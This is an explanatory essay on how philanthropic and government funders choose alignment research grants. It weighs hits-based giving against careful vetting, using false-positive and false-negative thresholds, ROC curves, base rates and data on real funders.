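# Funding many speculative alignment projects or only well-vetted ones: the trade-off between wasted grants and missed ones

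## Two ways to fund alignment research and two ways to be wrong

Alignment research aims to make AI systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still supervise and correct. The worry behind it, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, is that methods that work on today's models may stop working as systems become more capable and autonomous.

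The companies that build AI do part of the alignment research. Universities and small nonprofits do much of the rest, using grants from foundations, rich individuals and governments. A grantmaker (a person who investigates and recommends grants, usually with someone else's money) has to choose between proposals before anyone knows which will work. One policy is to fund many speculative projects and accept that most will fail. Another is to fund only projects that pass careful vetting and accept that some good ones will be rejected. A funder who wastes fewer grants usually misses more good projects, and vice versa.

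### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field and mainly spends the money of the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Most of its grants do not begin with an application. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes how a staff member spots a promising person or group, talks to them, and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigator looks into what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the grantee would do with more or less money. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months for complex or multi-year commitments. The investigator then writes a longer case, and senior staff approve or reject it, often within two weeks. Legal checks and payment follow, but the internal approval is effectively the final decision,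 since more than 99.5% of approved grants are paid.

Vetting is the reading, interviews, references and expert review that a funder uses to judge a project before that decision. Afterwards, scrutiny is fairly light. The investigator commonly checks in every six months, and by default Coefficient doesn't ask for a formal written report. When a renewable grant nears its end, staff investigate again, sometimes more quickly, and look mainly at what the grantee did with the first grant.

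The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other public bodies, by contrast invited researchers to apply through an open call. Under the institute's guidance, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent in a short expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Applicants who got through had four weeks to improve their proposal with advice from a research sponsor, and then a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full version. Winners receive their money monthly in arrears, against milestones, and must submit a final report.

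The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, roughly one in eight, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applicants. About 700 of the 740 or so rejections came at the first stage, where the institute judged applicants on a short form, and the published timetable allowed one week for reading those forms. If the project turned away something important, it most likely did so at that stage.

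The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the money available at £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. The government announced a second round at the same time, but the UK AI Security Institute now says on the programme's site, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding projects that will mostly fail, because a few large successes should outweigh the failures. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares about expected value should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky also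 claims that, in practice, much of the best philanthropy probably looks like the second grant, and he was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failing.

Karnofsky concludes from this that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, since strong evidence usually means that others have already explored the idea and paid for it. The funder also should not defer to expert consensus, avoid controversy, or expect to justify every grant in writing to outsiders. Few people should make the decision, because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but unexceptional. He supports this with a handful of famous historical successes, including the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the early work on the contraceptive pill. He concedes that these examples invite survivorship bias, because nobody has counted the failed bets made alongside them.

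Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later rewrite of the essay, keeps the two million-dollar grants and most of the principles but is more cautious. Coefficient now suspects that its models and intuitions err more often on the optimistic side, and it notes that failed bets can have real downsides. Both are practical reasons to prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. In Karnofsky's example, if the 10% chance is really 5%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one, and a funder would struggle to tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in advance.

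The rewrite also lists conditions for funding a risky project. Its goals must be clear enough that staff can say what success would look like, and the worst plausible outcome must be acceptable. Staff look for people with strong track records, even when the approach is unproven. Investigators forecast the odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out.

Coefficient also describes its own results in milder terms than the slogan. It expects some grants to have no impact, *many* to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. The disappointments it names include gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed public money never came. It gives no overall failure rate, so outsiders can't tell from these cases whether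 the successes have made up for the failures.

### How risky, and how closely examined

How much risk to accept and how closely to vet a project are separate choices, though people often talk as if speculative grants and lightly vetted grants were the same thing. Grants can be speculative or safe, with light or heavy vetting, and all four combinations exist. Karnofsky's essay is a good corrective because he wants both risky projects and a great deal of homework. His ideal grant comes from a specialist who knows the field deeply, is excited about someone few others appreciate, and turns out to have already thought about every objection a sceptical colleague raises.

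A project can be both risky and closely examined. One of the UK awards went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a way to train AI models that should make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. They don't yet know whether it works at a meaningful scale, but the proposal still had to pass both stages of review.

Risky projects can also get funded with very little vetting. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, makes rapid grants of up to $20,000. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's funders, applying takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes five days on average. Large grants can be approved quickly too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an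 institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation. That allows time for a fair amount of checking, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, but the institute is new and approval usually takes one to three months.

The clearest example of funding that is both safe and closely examined comes from outside AI. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, recommends charities with strong evidence behind them. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably a large renewal, such as Coefficient's grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Coefficient had already supported Epoch for four years, but the new grant was more than double all the earlier support combined, and Coefficient's standard process lets a renewal skip the opening stage only if it isn't much larger than the last grant.

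The last category, safe and lightly examined grants, covers routine renewals of about the same size. Exit grants probably belong here too. When Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team declines to renew a grant, it often funds the group for one more year at the same level to ease the transition.

A single funder can vet some grants much less closely than others. Open Philanthropy at one time let each programme officer make up to 10% of their grants through a much shorter approval process, with only basic checks. A funder can therefore choose how quickly and carefully to vet projects separately from how speculative those projects should be.

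### False positives and false negatives

Whatever the policy, a decision on a single proposal can end in four ways.

| | The project is worth its cost | The project is not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The funder says yes** | Good grant | False positive |
| **The funder says no** | False negative | Good rejection |

A false positive is a funded project that turns out not to be worth its cost. A false negative is a rejected project that would have been worth its cost. Both terms describe outcomes, which are easy to confuse with the quality of the funder's decision.

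Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals at $100,000 each. Ten are hits worth $5 million each, the other 190 are duds worth nothing, and the funder can't tell them apart. Each proposal then has a 5% chance of being worth $5 million, so its expected value is $250,000, two and a half times its cost. The funder should fund all of them. It would spend $20 million and get $50 million of value. The 190 duds would be false positives, but funding each one would have been a good decision given what the funder knew.

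A funder who rejected all 200 proposals would be right about 190 of them but would give up $50 million of value to save $20 million. Counting correct decisions is a poor way to judge a grantmaker when the two errors differ this much in size. The relative cost of the errors should set the bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder approves a grant.

Whether a single grant succeeds or fails is weak evidence of whether funding it was a good decision. Someone who approves a proposal without reading it may get lucky. A fairer test is whether the decision made sense given what the funder knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. Tracking forecasts helps funders apply this test. If a grantmaker gives 50 projects a 10% chance each and about five succeed, the judgement was sound even though 45 failed. If none succeeds, that is a reason to doubt the forecasts.

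False negatives are harder to learn from, because a rejected project often never happens. They come to light mostly when somebody else funds the work. Dennis Slamon's research on a genetic link in one type of breast cancer led to the drug Herceptin, but his grant application for that research failed. According to the Good Science Project, quoting the *New York Times*, he got started only after a patient's grateful wife helped him find money from Revlon, the cosmetics company. The rejection was a false negative, but the drug's later success can't show whether the reviewers were unreasonable given the information they had.

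Researchers can also follow a whole group of applicants. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* covers 671 applications in the social sciences and 668 in the life sciences. On average, the winners in both fields did better than the rejected applicants, but the most eminent rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the winners. This comparison favors the rejected applicants because it compares only the top ones with all the winners, and citations are only a rough measure of value. Still, it suggests that some strong candidates were rejected.

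### What funders did in 2025

AI safety funders differ enormously in the size of their grants. The totals and counts below come from Manifund's survey, which describes its numbers as often best guesses from public information; each mean is the total divided by the count. Besides Coefficient, the table includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money; Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that backs academic research; the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small early-stage grants until it closed in August 2026; and Manifund, a platform where projects post their proposals in public.

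| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $400,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9M | 144 | $41,000 |

If the UK Alignment Project's whole £27m went to its 60 projects, the average award would be £450,000, close to the second row. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

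These figures cover AI safety broadly, including policy work and training, so alignment research is only part of them. The Coefficient row is the least reliable because it adds up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general, and staff keep adding older grants to those lists. Coefficient's own count for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is easier to check. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected to give. Manifund's 144 are distinct projects, and several donors may have paid for the same one.

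Even with that slack, Coefficient's mean grant is about 43 times Manifund's. This is weak evidence about which of them takes more risk, but it does affect how much vetting makes sense. For example, an investigation that costs $5,000 in staff time would add 0.3% to the cost of an average Coefficient grant and 12% to that of an average Manifund one. The funders also differ in who decides. Coefficient relies on specialist staff and their managers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund pools the estimates of a dozen evaluators, and Manifund gives some people budgets to award on their own judgement.

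The range has widened since. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year, totalling $9.15 million, or about $7,000 each. Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant so far to a single new alignment organisation, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the remaining $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The firm part alone is nearly twelve times BlueDot's total. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

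## How the cost of each error sets the bar for a grant

Whether a grant is for $7,000 or $108 million, the funder has to decide how unlikely to succeed a project can be and still deserve the money. The answer depends on what each error costs. Suppose a proposal costs c and has a chance p of being a hit worth B. If it turns out to be a dud, the funder loses c and the project may also do some harm, h. The funder gains B − c with probability p and loses c + h with probability 1 − p, so the grant is worth making when

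p(B − c) > (1 − p)(c + h)

which rearranges to

p > (c + h) / (B + h)

In the earlier pool of 200 proposals, each grant costs $100,000, a hit is worth $5 million and duds do no harm. A grant therefore breaks even on average if it has a 2% chance of being a hit. The pool's 5% hit rate is comfortably above that.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoff. If a hit is worth $1 million instead of $5 million, a project needs a 10% chance of success. Harm from duds also matters, because the pool has 19 duds for every hit. Harm of $50,000 per dud raises the threshold only to 3%, but at about $158,000 per dud, funding the whole pool is no longer worthwhile, even though a hit is worth more than 30 times that amount.

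This rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For a grant in the example pool, the net benefit is $4.9 million and the net harm is $100,000, so the threshold is again 2%.

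Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the value. B therefore has to be the value of the project *if it succeeds*. A grantmaker would count the risk of failure twice by marking a $5 million hit down to $250,000 because the project will probably fail, and then multiplying by 5% again. The proposal would seem to be worth $12,500, and the grantmaker would reject it.

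They also point out that doctors rarely use the model, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. Many grantmakers would probably find a 2% threshold implausible too, and with some reason, because the proposals with the highest estimates will include a disproportionate number of overestimates. If a funder's estimates are twice as high as the true chances, a proposal needs an estimate of 4% to have a true chance of 2%.

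### When review pays for itself

Funding the whole example pool nets $30 million. Now suppose the funder reviews every proposal first, and reviewers approve 70% of the true hits (the hit rate) and 20% of the duds (the false-alarm rate). The funder then makes 45 grants, 7 to hits and 38 to duds. It spends $4.5 million and gets $35 million, a net gain of $30.5 million.

The review adds only $500,000, or $2,500 per proposal reviewed, so it would lose money if each investigation took $5,000 of staff time. The reviewers turned away 152 duds, but they also turned away three hits. The 155 rejected proposals would have cost $15.5 million and produced $15 million, so rejecting them all was only slightly better than funding them all.

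Review is worth much more if duds do harm. If each dud does $50,000 of damage, funding every proposal nets $20.5 million, while funding only those that pass review nets $28.6 million. Review is then worth up to $40,500 per proposal, and nearly all of the increase comes from avoiding the damage that the 152 rejected duds would have done.

### Scarce money and plentiful money

These calculations assume that the funder can pay for every proposal it likes. Suppose instead that it has $4.5 million, enough for 45 grants, and that duds are harmless again. If it picks 45 proposals at random, it gets 2.25 hits on average. If it funds the 45 that passed review, with the same reviewers and error rates as before, it gets 7, roughly three times as many for the same money.

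Review is worth paying for here even if the money comes out of the grant budget. Without review, the funder has to make 20 grants to find one hit, which costs $2 million. With review, the funder reads about 29 proposals and makes six or seven grants, which cost about $643,000. The difference would cover up to $47,500 of review per proposal, 19 times what the review was worth when money was unlimited.

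A wasted grant displaces a better one when money is scarce, but when money is plentiful the only losses are the money spent and any harm the project does. Multiplying c by the bar, meaning the value per dollar of the best grant the funder would otherwise make, lets the threshold formula cover both cases. A harmless $100,000 project in the example pool needs a 2% chance of success to meet a bar of $1 of value per dollar, 6% to meet a bar of $3, and 10% to meet a bar of $5.

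The Long-Term Future Fund was clearly short of money while it operated. In *The grant decision boundary*, which describes disguised versions of grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, it told donors that more money would buy projects of similar or slightly lower quality. A wasted grant therefore displaced a project nearly as good as the weaker projects the fund supported.

A failed grant costs Coefficient Giving much less than it cost the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and committed $352 million in August alone. Yet it expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, and it says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting pitch for Coefficient's AI teams, describes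 the same shortage across the field, where dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years. A rich funder can also keep its money for next year, so its bar will usually be above $1 per dollar.

### The curve of hits against false alarms

The 70% and 20% in the example depend on both the reviewers and how high a score the funder demands. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain this with signal detection theory in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Reviewers give each proposal a score, and hits tend to score higher than duds, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the bar therefore lets in more duds along with more hits.

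Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible bar gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the funder rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where the funder approves everything. Reviewers who do no better than chance produce a straight diagonal line, while good reviewers produce a curve that bows towards the top left corner.

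The area under the curve measures a reviewer's accuracy as the chance that they score a random hit higher than a random dud. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 is perfect.

A single pair of rates isn't enough to draw the whole curve, so the example also assumes that the scores of hits and duds follow bell curves with the same spread. Under that assumption, reviewers who pass 70% of hits and 20% of duds have an area under the curve of 0.83. The table shows the results for the example pool as the funder moves the bar, excluding the cost of the review.

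| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Grants | Net value, harmless duds | Net value, $50,000 harm per dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 13 | $18.2M | $17.7M |
| 20% | 70% | 45 | $30.5M | $28.6M |
| 39% | 86% | 82 | $34.8M | $31.1M |
| 50% | 91% | 104 | $35.3M | $30.5M |
| 80% | 99% | 162 | $33.1M | $25.5M |
| 100% | 100% | 200 | $30.0M | $20.5M |

The review that was worth only $2,500 per proposal set the bar for approval too high. With the same reviewers and proposals, approving 104 proposals instead of 45 raises the net gain to $35.3 million and makes the review worth about $26,000 per proposal. A funder with plenty of money could easily see the first result and abolish review as a waste of time, when it would have been better to approve more proposals.

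Swets and colleagues put the best point on the curve where its slope equals the number of duds per hit, multiplied by the net cost of funding a dud and divided by the net gain from funding a hit. In the example pool this is 19 × $100,000 / $4.9 million, or about 0.39. At that slope, funding another 10% of the duds (19 grants, costing $1.9 million) brings in another 3.9% of the hits, also worth $1.9 million. Beyond that point, the extra duds cost more than the extra hits are worth. The National Academies' *Appendix D* reaches the same point by minimising the combined burden of false positives and false negatives.

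If each dud does $50,000 of harm, the slope at the best point on the curve rises to 0.58. The curve is steeper where the bar is higher, so the funder should raise its bar and make about 82 grants.

A tight budget also makes the funder stricter. With $4.5 million it can afford only the 45 highest-scoring proposals, which gives exactly the 70% and 20% it started with. The last proposal funded has about a 6% chance of being a hit, so its expected return is about $3 per dollar. Wasting $100,000 therefore costs the funder about $300,000 in expected value, because the money could have funded another proposal almost as good as the last one.

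### How common hits are

The best bar depends as much on the base rate, the share of proposals that are hits, as on the costs. If the pool contained four hits instead of ten, funding everything would break even. The best bar would approve about 75% of the hits and 25% of the duds, for a net gain of $9.9 million, so review would be worth nearly $50,000 per proposal. With one hit in the pool, funding everything would lose $15 million. The best bar would approve about nine proposals and probably miss the hit, and review would be worth less than $5,000 per proposal.

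Review is therefore most valuable when the funder would otherwise be close to indifferent between funding a proposal and rejecting it. Reading proposals closely adds little if nearly all of them are worth funding, and if successful projects are extremely rare, even fairly good reviewers will mostly pick ones that fail.

Nobody knows the base rate for speculative alignment research, and 5% is only an assumption. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* suggests measuring something similar by taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their greatest successes, and dividing by everything they spent. The proposal treats a result about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, as a convincing case for hits-based giving. Dividing by total spending would account for the failures, but the result would be weak evidence of how many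 *future* alignment proposals will be hits, and people could easily disagree about which successes to credit to a foundation.

### A different bar and a better review

A funder can change its error rates by moving the bar, which trades one error for the other, or by improving its review, which can reduce both. People often confuse the two. A funder that rejects 95% of bad proposals may still have poor reviewers if it also rejects most of the good ones.

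Breast cancer screening provides an example of a real improvement. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which six general radiologists first read mammograms in their usual way. Months later, they read the mammograms again with a checklist of features to rate and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. The area under their curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they could catch 80% of cancers instead of 67%. Alternatively, they could still catch 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%.

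A grantmaker whose reviewers improved by the same amount would face the same choice. In the example pool, catching another 13% of the hits is worth about $6.4 million, while letting in 12% fewer duds saves about $2.3 million. The grantmaker should therefore use better review mainly to find more hits, unless each dud does more than about $180,000 of harm. By contrast, people usually talk about vetting as a way to keep bad projects out.

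In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tests whether a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, adds new information about a proposal or only lowers the bar. Wang points out that a funder that just wants to support more projects can lower its bar directly. The case for the golden ticket therefore depends on whether a lone enthusiast knows something that is lost when the panel averages its scores.

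Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. One rule picked the papers with the highest average scores, which amounts to lowering the bar. Another picked papers whose top score stood out most from the next one, after adjusting for the average. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, the papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations. Picking papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

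This is decent evidence against using a gap in scores as a signal, but weaker evidence against golden tickets themselves. None of these reviewers had a ticket to use, and a reviewer with only one might choose more wisely than these scores suggest. The papers were also finished work, which is easier to judge than a proposal, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible rejections.

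Wang also describes a natural experiment in which a funder lowered its bar. After an American stimulus law gave it extra money, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed the cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, and their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others. This suggests that the projects just below the cutoff were not obviously worse value, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

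These estimates depend on how accurate the reviewers are, and 0.83 may be much too high. Among 6,873 grants that the same institute funded, the area was only 0.52 for predicting which would produce a top-decile paper, although this excludes rejected applications. If reviewers in the example pool were that poor, 45 reviewed grants would contain about 2.5 hits instead of 7. If money were unlimited and duds did no harm, the funder would do best to ignore the reviewers and fund everything.

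### Other models of a hits-based portfolio

Drug companies face a similar problem, since they screen huge numbers of molecules to find a few that work. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, model this by giving each candidate a test score and a true value, with some correlation between them. They compare screening more candidates, which allows a stricter bar, with using a more accurate test. In much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of approved candidates that succeed more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates hardly helped.

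If grant review works the same way, an open call that attracts 800 applications instead of 80 is a big improvement only when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones. Otherwise, the funder mostly gets more proposals without choosing well among them. But even with poor reviewers, the funder could benefit from a larger pool if it contained a higher share of hits.

Scannell and Bosley also study candidates that must pass several tests in a row. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates per success, while three tests with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. Each extra test removes some good candidates along with the bad ones.

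The example pool gives a similar result. Suppose the 45 approved proposals go through a second review with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first review's. About 12 or 13 proposals survive, and the share that are hits rises from 16% to 39%, so a funder that judged itself by its success rate would think the second review had helped. But the expected number of hits falls from 7 to 4.9, and the net gain falls from $30.5 million to about $23.3 million.

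The drug model puts so much weight on the success rate because each later stage of drug development costs more per candidate, so letting a bad candidate through is expensive. That assumption is reasonable for clinical trials. It fits a grant programme much less well if the grant is the main expense and the funder can easily stop after one round, but it fits better if a small grant tends to lead to much larger ones.

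In both of these models, every success adds value. In a third kind, only the *best* project in each field counts, perhaps because one good solution makes the others unnecessary. Suppose project values follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Each new grant in a field then adds less than the last, because it helps only if its project beats all the earlier ones. The funder does best by dividing its grants roughly in proportion to each field's average project value. With 40 grants and two fields whose projects are worth $3 million and $1 million on average, it would make about 30 grants in the first and 10 in the second. A funder that added up the values of all the projects would put all 40 in the first.

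### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the example pool, the values of successes add up, but real alignment projects may well overlap. Suppose any one hit would solve the same problem, so further hits are worth nothing. If each grant has an independent 5% chance of being a hit, the first grant has an expected value of $250,000, but the nineteenth is worth slightly less than the $100,000 it costs. The funder should stop after 18 grants, even though there's a 40% chance that none of them has worked.

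Projects can also depend on each other in the opposite way. If two projects are only useful when both succeed, and each has an independent 5% chance, there is a 0.25% chance that both will succeed. Together they cost $200,000, so the combined result would have to be worth at least $80 million. A grantmaker who evaluated either project alone would see no value in it, and one who assumed the other project would succeed would be far too optimistic.

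Sorting every project into hits and duds is another simplification, and it affects the result a lot. Coefficient Giving says many grants fall between the two. Suppose each "dud" in the example pool actually produces $60,000 of value, perhaps by training a researcher or ruling out an idea. It's still a bad grant, because it cost $100,000. But funding the whole pool now nets $41.4 million, while funding only the 45 proposals that pass review nets $32.8 million. Hits also vary in size, and missing the largest one loses far more than missing an average one.

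Perhaps the most serious problem is that nobody knows what a successful alignment project is worth in dollars. The $5 million in the example is invented, and a real grantmaker's figure would be only somewhat less arbitrary. But the rule can work without a dollar figure. Swets and colleagues note that someone who can't estimate the individual costs and benefits can use their ratio instead. A grantmaker can ask how many harmless duds they would fund to get one more hit. In the example pool the answer is 49, which gives the 2% threshold. Someone who would accept only ten duds for each hit should require about a 9% chance of success.

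Even a ratio only suits a funder who is willing to trade any bad outcome for enough good, and many people aren't. Under the formula, a large enough benefit can justify any harm, whereas Coefficient's own conditions require the worst plausible outcome to be acceptable. A funder with such a limit has to apply it separately, before working out whether the expected value is high enough.

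## The case for many speculative grants

So far, every hit in the example pool has been worth $5 million. People who favour speculative grants usually assume instead that one success can be worth more than all the others together. Suppose one of the ten hits is worth $41 million and the other nine are worth $1 million each. The total is still $50 million, so funding all 200 proposals still nets $30 million.

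If reviewers approve 70% of hits, large and small alike, and 20% of duds, the average net gain is still $30.5 million, even when the hits differ in value. But suppose the big hit is an odd-looking project that reviewers approve only 40% of the time. On average the funder then gets $16.4 million from it and $6.3 million from the other nine, and spends about $4.5 million on 45 grants. The net gain drops to $18.2 million, far below the $30 million from funding everything.

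Six times out of ten, the funder rejects the big hit and nets about $1.9 million. It might never notice, because that looks like a modest success and nothing in its records shows what it missed.

The argument therefore holds only if reviewers are biased against the best projects, and how biased they must be depends on the bar and the budget. With this strict bar and plenty of money, funding everything does better if the big hit's chance of approval is below about 69%. With a looser bar, at which reviewers approve 91% of ordinary hits and half the duds, the threshold is a little below 80%.

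The result reverses when money is scarce. A funder who can afford only 45 grants gets about $22.7 million of value by following the biased reviewers and about $11.2 million by picking at random. Random picks do better only if reviewers approve the big hit less than 12% of the time, which would mean they approve it less often than a typical dud. So the argument is much stronger for Coefficient Giving, which is short of staff time, than for the Long-Term Future Fund, which was short of money.

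### Why the best projects might look bad

Karnofsky gives a reason to expect this bias in his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. His ideal hit is an important idea whose potential most of the world doesn't see. Most people who hear about it will be sceptical, and the evidence for it will be thin or hard to explain. He adds that philanthropists are better placed than governments or companies to back such ideas, because they don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide audience.

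The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar argument for its own existence. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the field needs funders who will back "weirder" projects and move quickly without waiting for consensus. The fund has since closed, so if it was right about the shortage, such funders are probably scarcer now.

However, ideas can look bad because they are bad. Karnofsky himself warns that a funder who backs exciting projects nobody else supports may be choosing ones that others rejected for good reasons. He says such a funder needs to do more homework. The funder has to know the field better than the people who rejected the projects, or trust someone who does.

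He also argues from a few historical cases, without measuring how often reviewers reject the best ideas. The rejections of the Herceptin research and of eminent applicants are consistent with his argument, but Wang's study of conference papers is evidence against it. The calculation depends on how much less often reviewers approve projects that would become huge successes than ones that would become ordinary successes, and none of this evidence provides that number.

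### The comparison with venture capital

Venture capitalists invest in young companies, expect to lose money on many of them, and make most of their profit on a few. Karnofsky thinks philanthropy is similar and may suit a hits-based approach even better, because a foundation can wait decades for results and doesn't need to earn anything back.

The comparison shows that a high failure rate can go with excellent overall results, but it gives much less support to light vetting. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* suggests that many investors may research their investments even more closely than Open Philanthropy did. It adds that with poor selection, hits-based giving could turn into random giving, which would do about as well as the average project in the area. A commenter there, who claims only a slight connection to the industry, says instead that investors succeed because prestigious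 firms attract the best founders and can choose from a strong pool with little checking. If this is right, investors succeed partly because their base rate is high.

Investors also eventually learn what a company was worth, because someone buys the shares or the company closes. Alignment agendas have no such test, so a funder with a long run of failures can keep believing that a big success is still to come. Investors can't lose more than they put in, whereas an alignment project can do damage well beyond the size of its grant. A successful investment also helps pay for the next one, while a successful grantee usually asks for more money.

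### Not knowing which approach will work

Researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, and funders can't settle the question. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It funds a range of work that seems useful in many possible futures.

Spreading grants across research directions can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there are five directions, exactly one of them can work, and nobody knows which. A project in the right direction has a 25% chance of succeeding, so any given project has a 5% chance. If a funder puts ten grants into one direction, it has a 19% chance of at least one success. If it makes two grants in each direction, the chance is 44%.

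The expected number of successes is 0.5 either way. Spreading the money avoids paying for second and third solutions to the same problem, so it helps only when those extra solutions add little. The projects also have to differ from one another. Forty grants for variations on one popular method are less varied than five grants for five different methods, even if all forty look speculative.

This is a good argument for variety, but it has little bearing on vetting. A funder could examine every proposal closely and still choose the best two in each direction. The argument also depends on two grants being enough to give a direction a fair try. If a direction needs a large team and a lot of computing power, ten small grants across five directions might fail in all five.

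### Small grants and enormous stakes

If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a $100,000 grant seems trivial compared with the possible benefit. Under the earlier threshold formula, a harmless project that would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded needs only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success to justify the grant.

Nobody can tell a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the second would be a waste of money. High stakes also raise the value of every relevant proposal, so they are a reason to spend more on the whole field, but they don't help a funder with a fixed budget choose between two proposals. And if a project could make a catastrophe more likely, high stakes increase the harm from funding it by mistake.

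### Less time

Some people have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do most human intellectual work within a few years. Berger writes that they have predicted progress much better than he has, and Coefficient now has a team preparing for the possibility that they are right. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too late does far more harm than giving too early, because new organisations need years to build credibility and train staff.

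If the ten equal hits in the earlier pool steadily lose value until they are worth nothing after three years, a three-month review costs a twelfth of their value. At the looser bar, that review would still net about $31.5 million, slightly more than the $30 million from funding everything at once. A six-month review would net only $27.7 million. If the hits took 20 years to lose all their value, a three-month delay would cost less than $600,000.

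Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against *slow* vetting. A funder can do the same checks faster, as Coefficient did when it changed its approval process for a large call for technical safety proposals in 2025.

They also weaken the case for some speculative grants. The best-known successes took years to grow, and a training programme that starts today may not have that long. Berger describes the same tension in his own plans. Helping to create new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can bring greater benefits later. If he had to choose, he would put longer-term growth ahead of a big increase in AI giving in 2026.

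### What grew out of $250,000

The success funders cite most readily is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Berger says that in 2019 Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, which was then a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and is moving to three fellowships a year.

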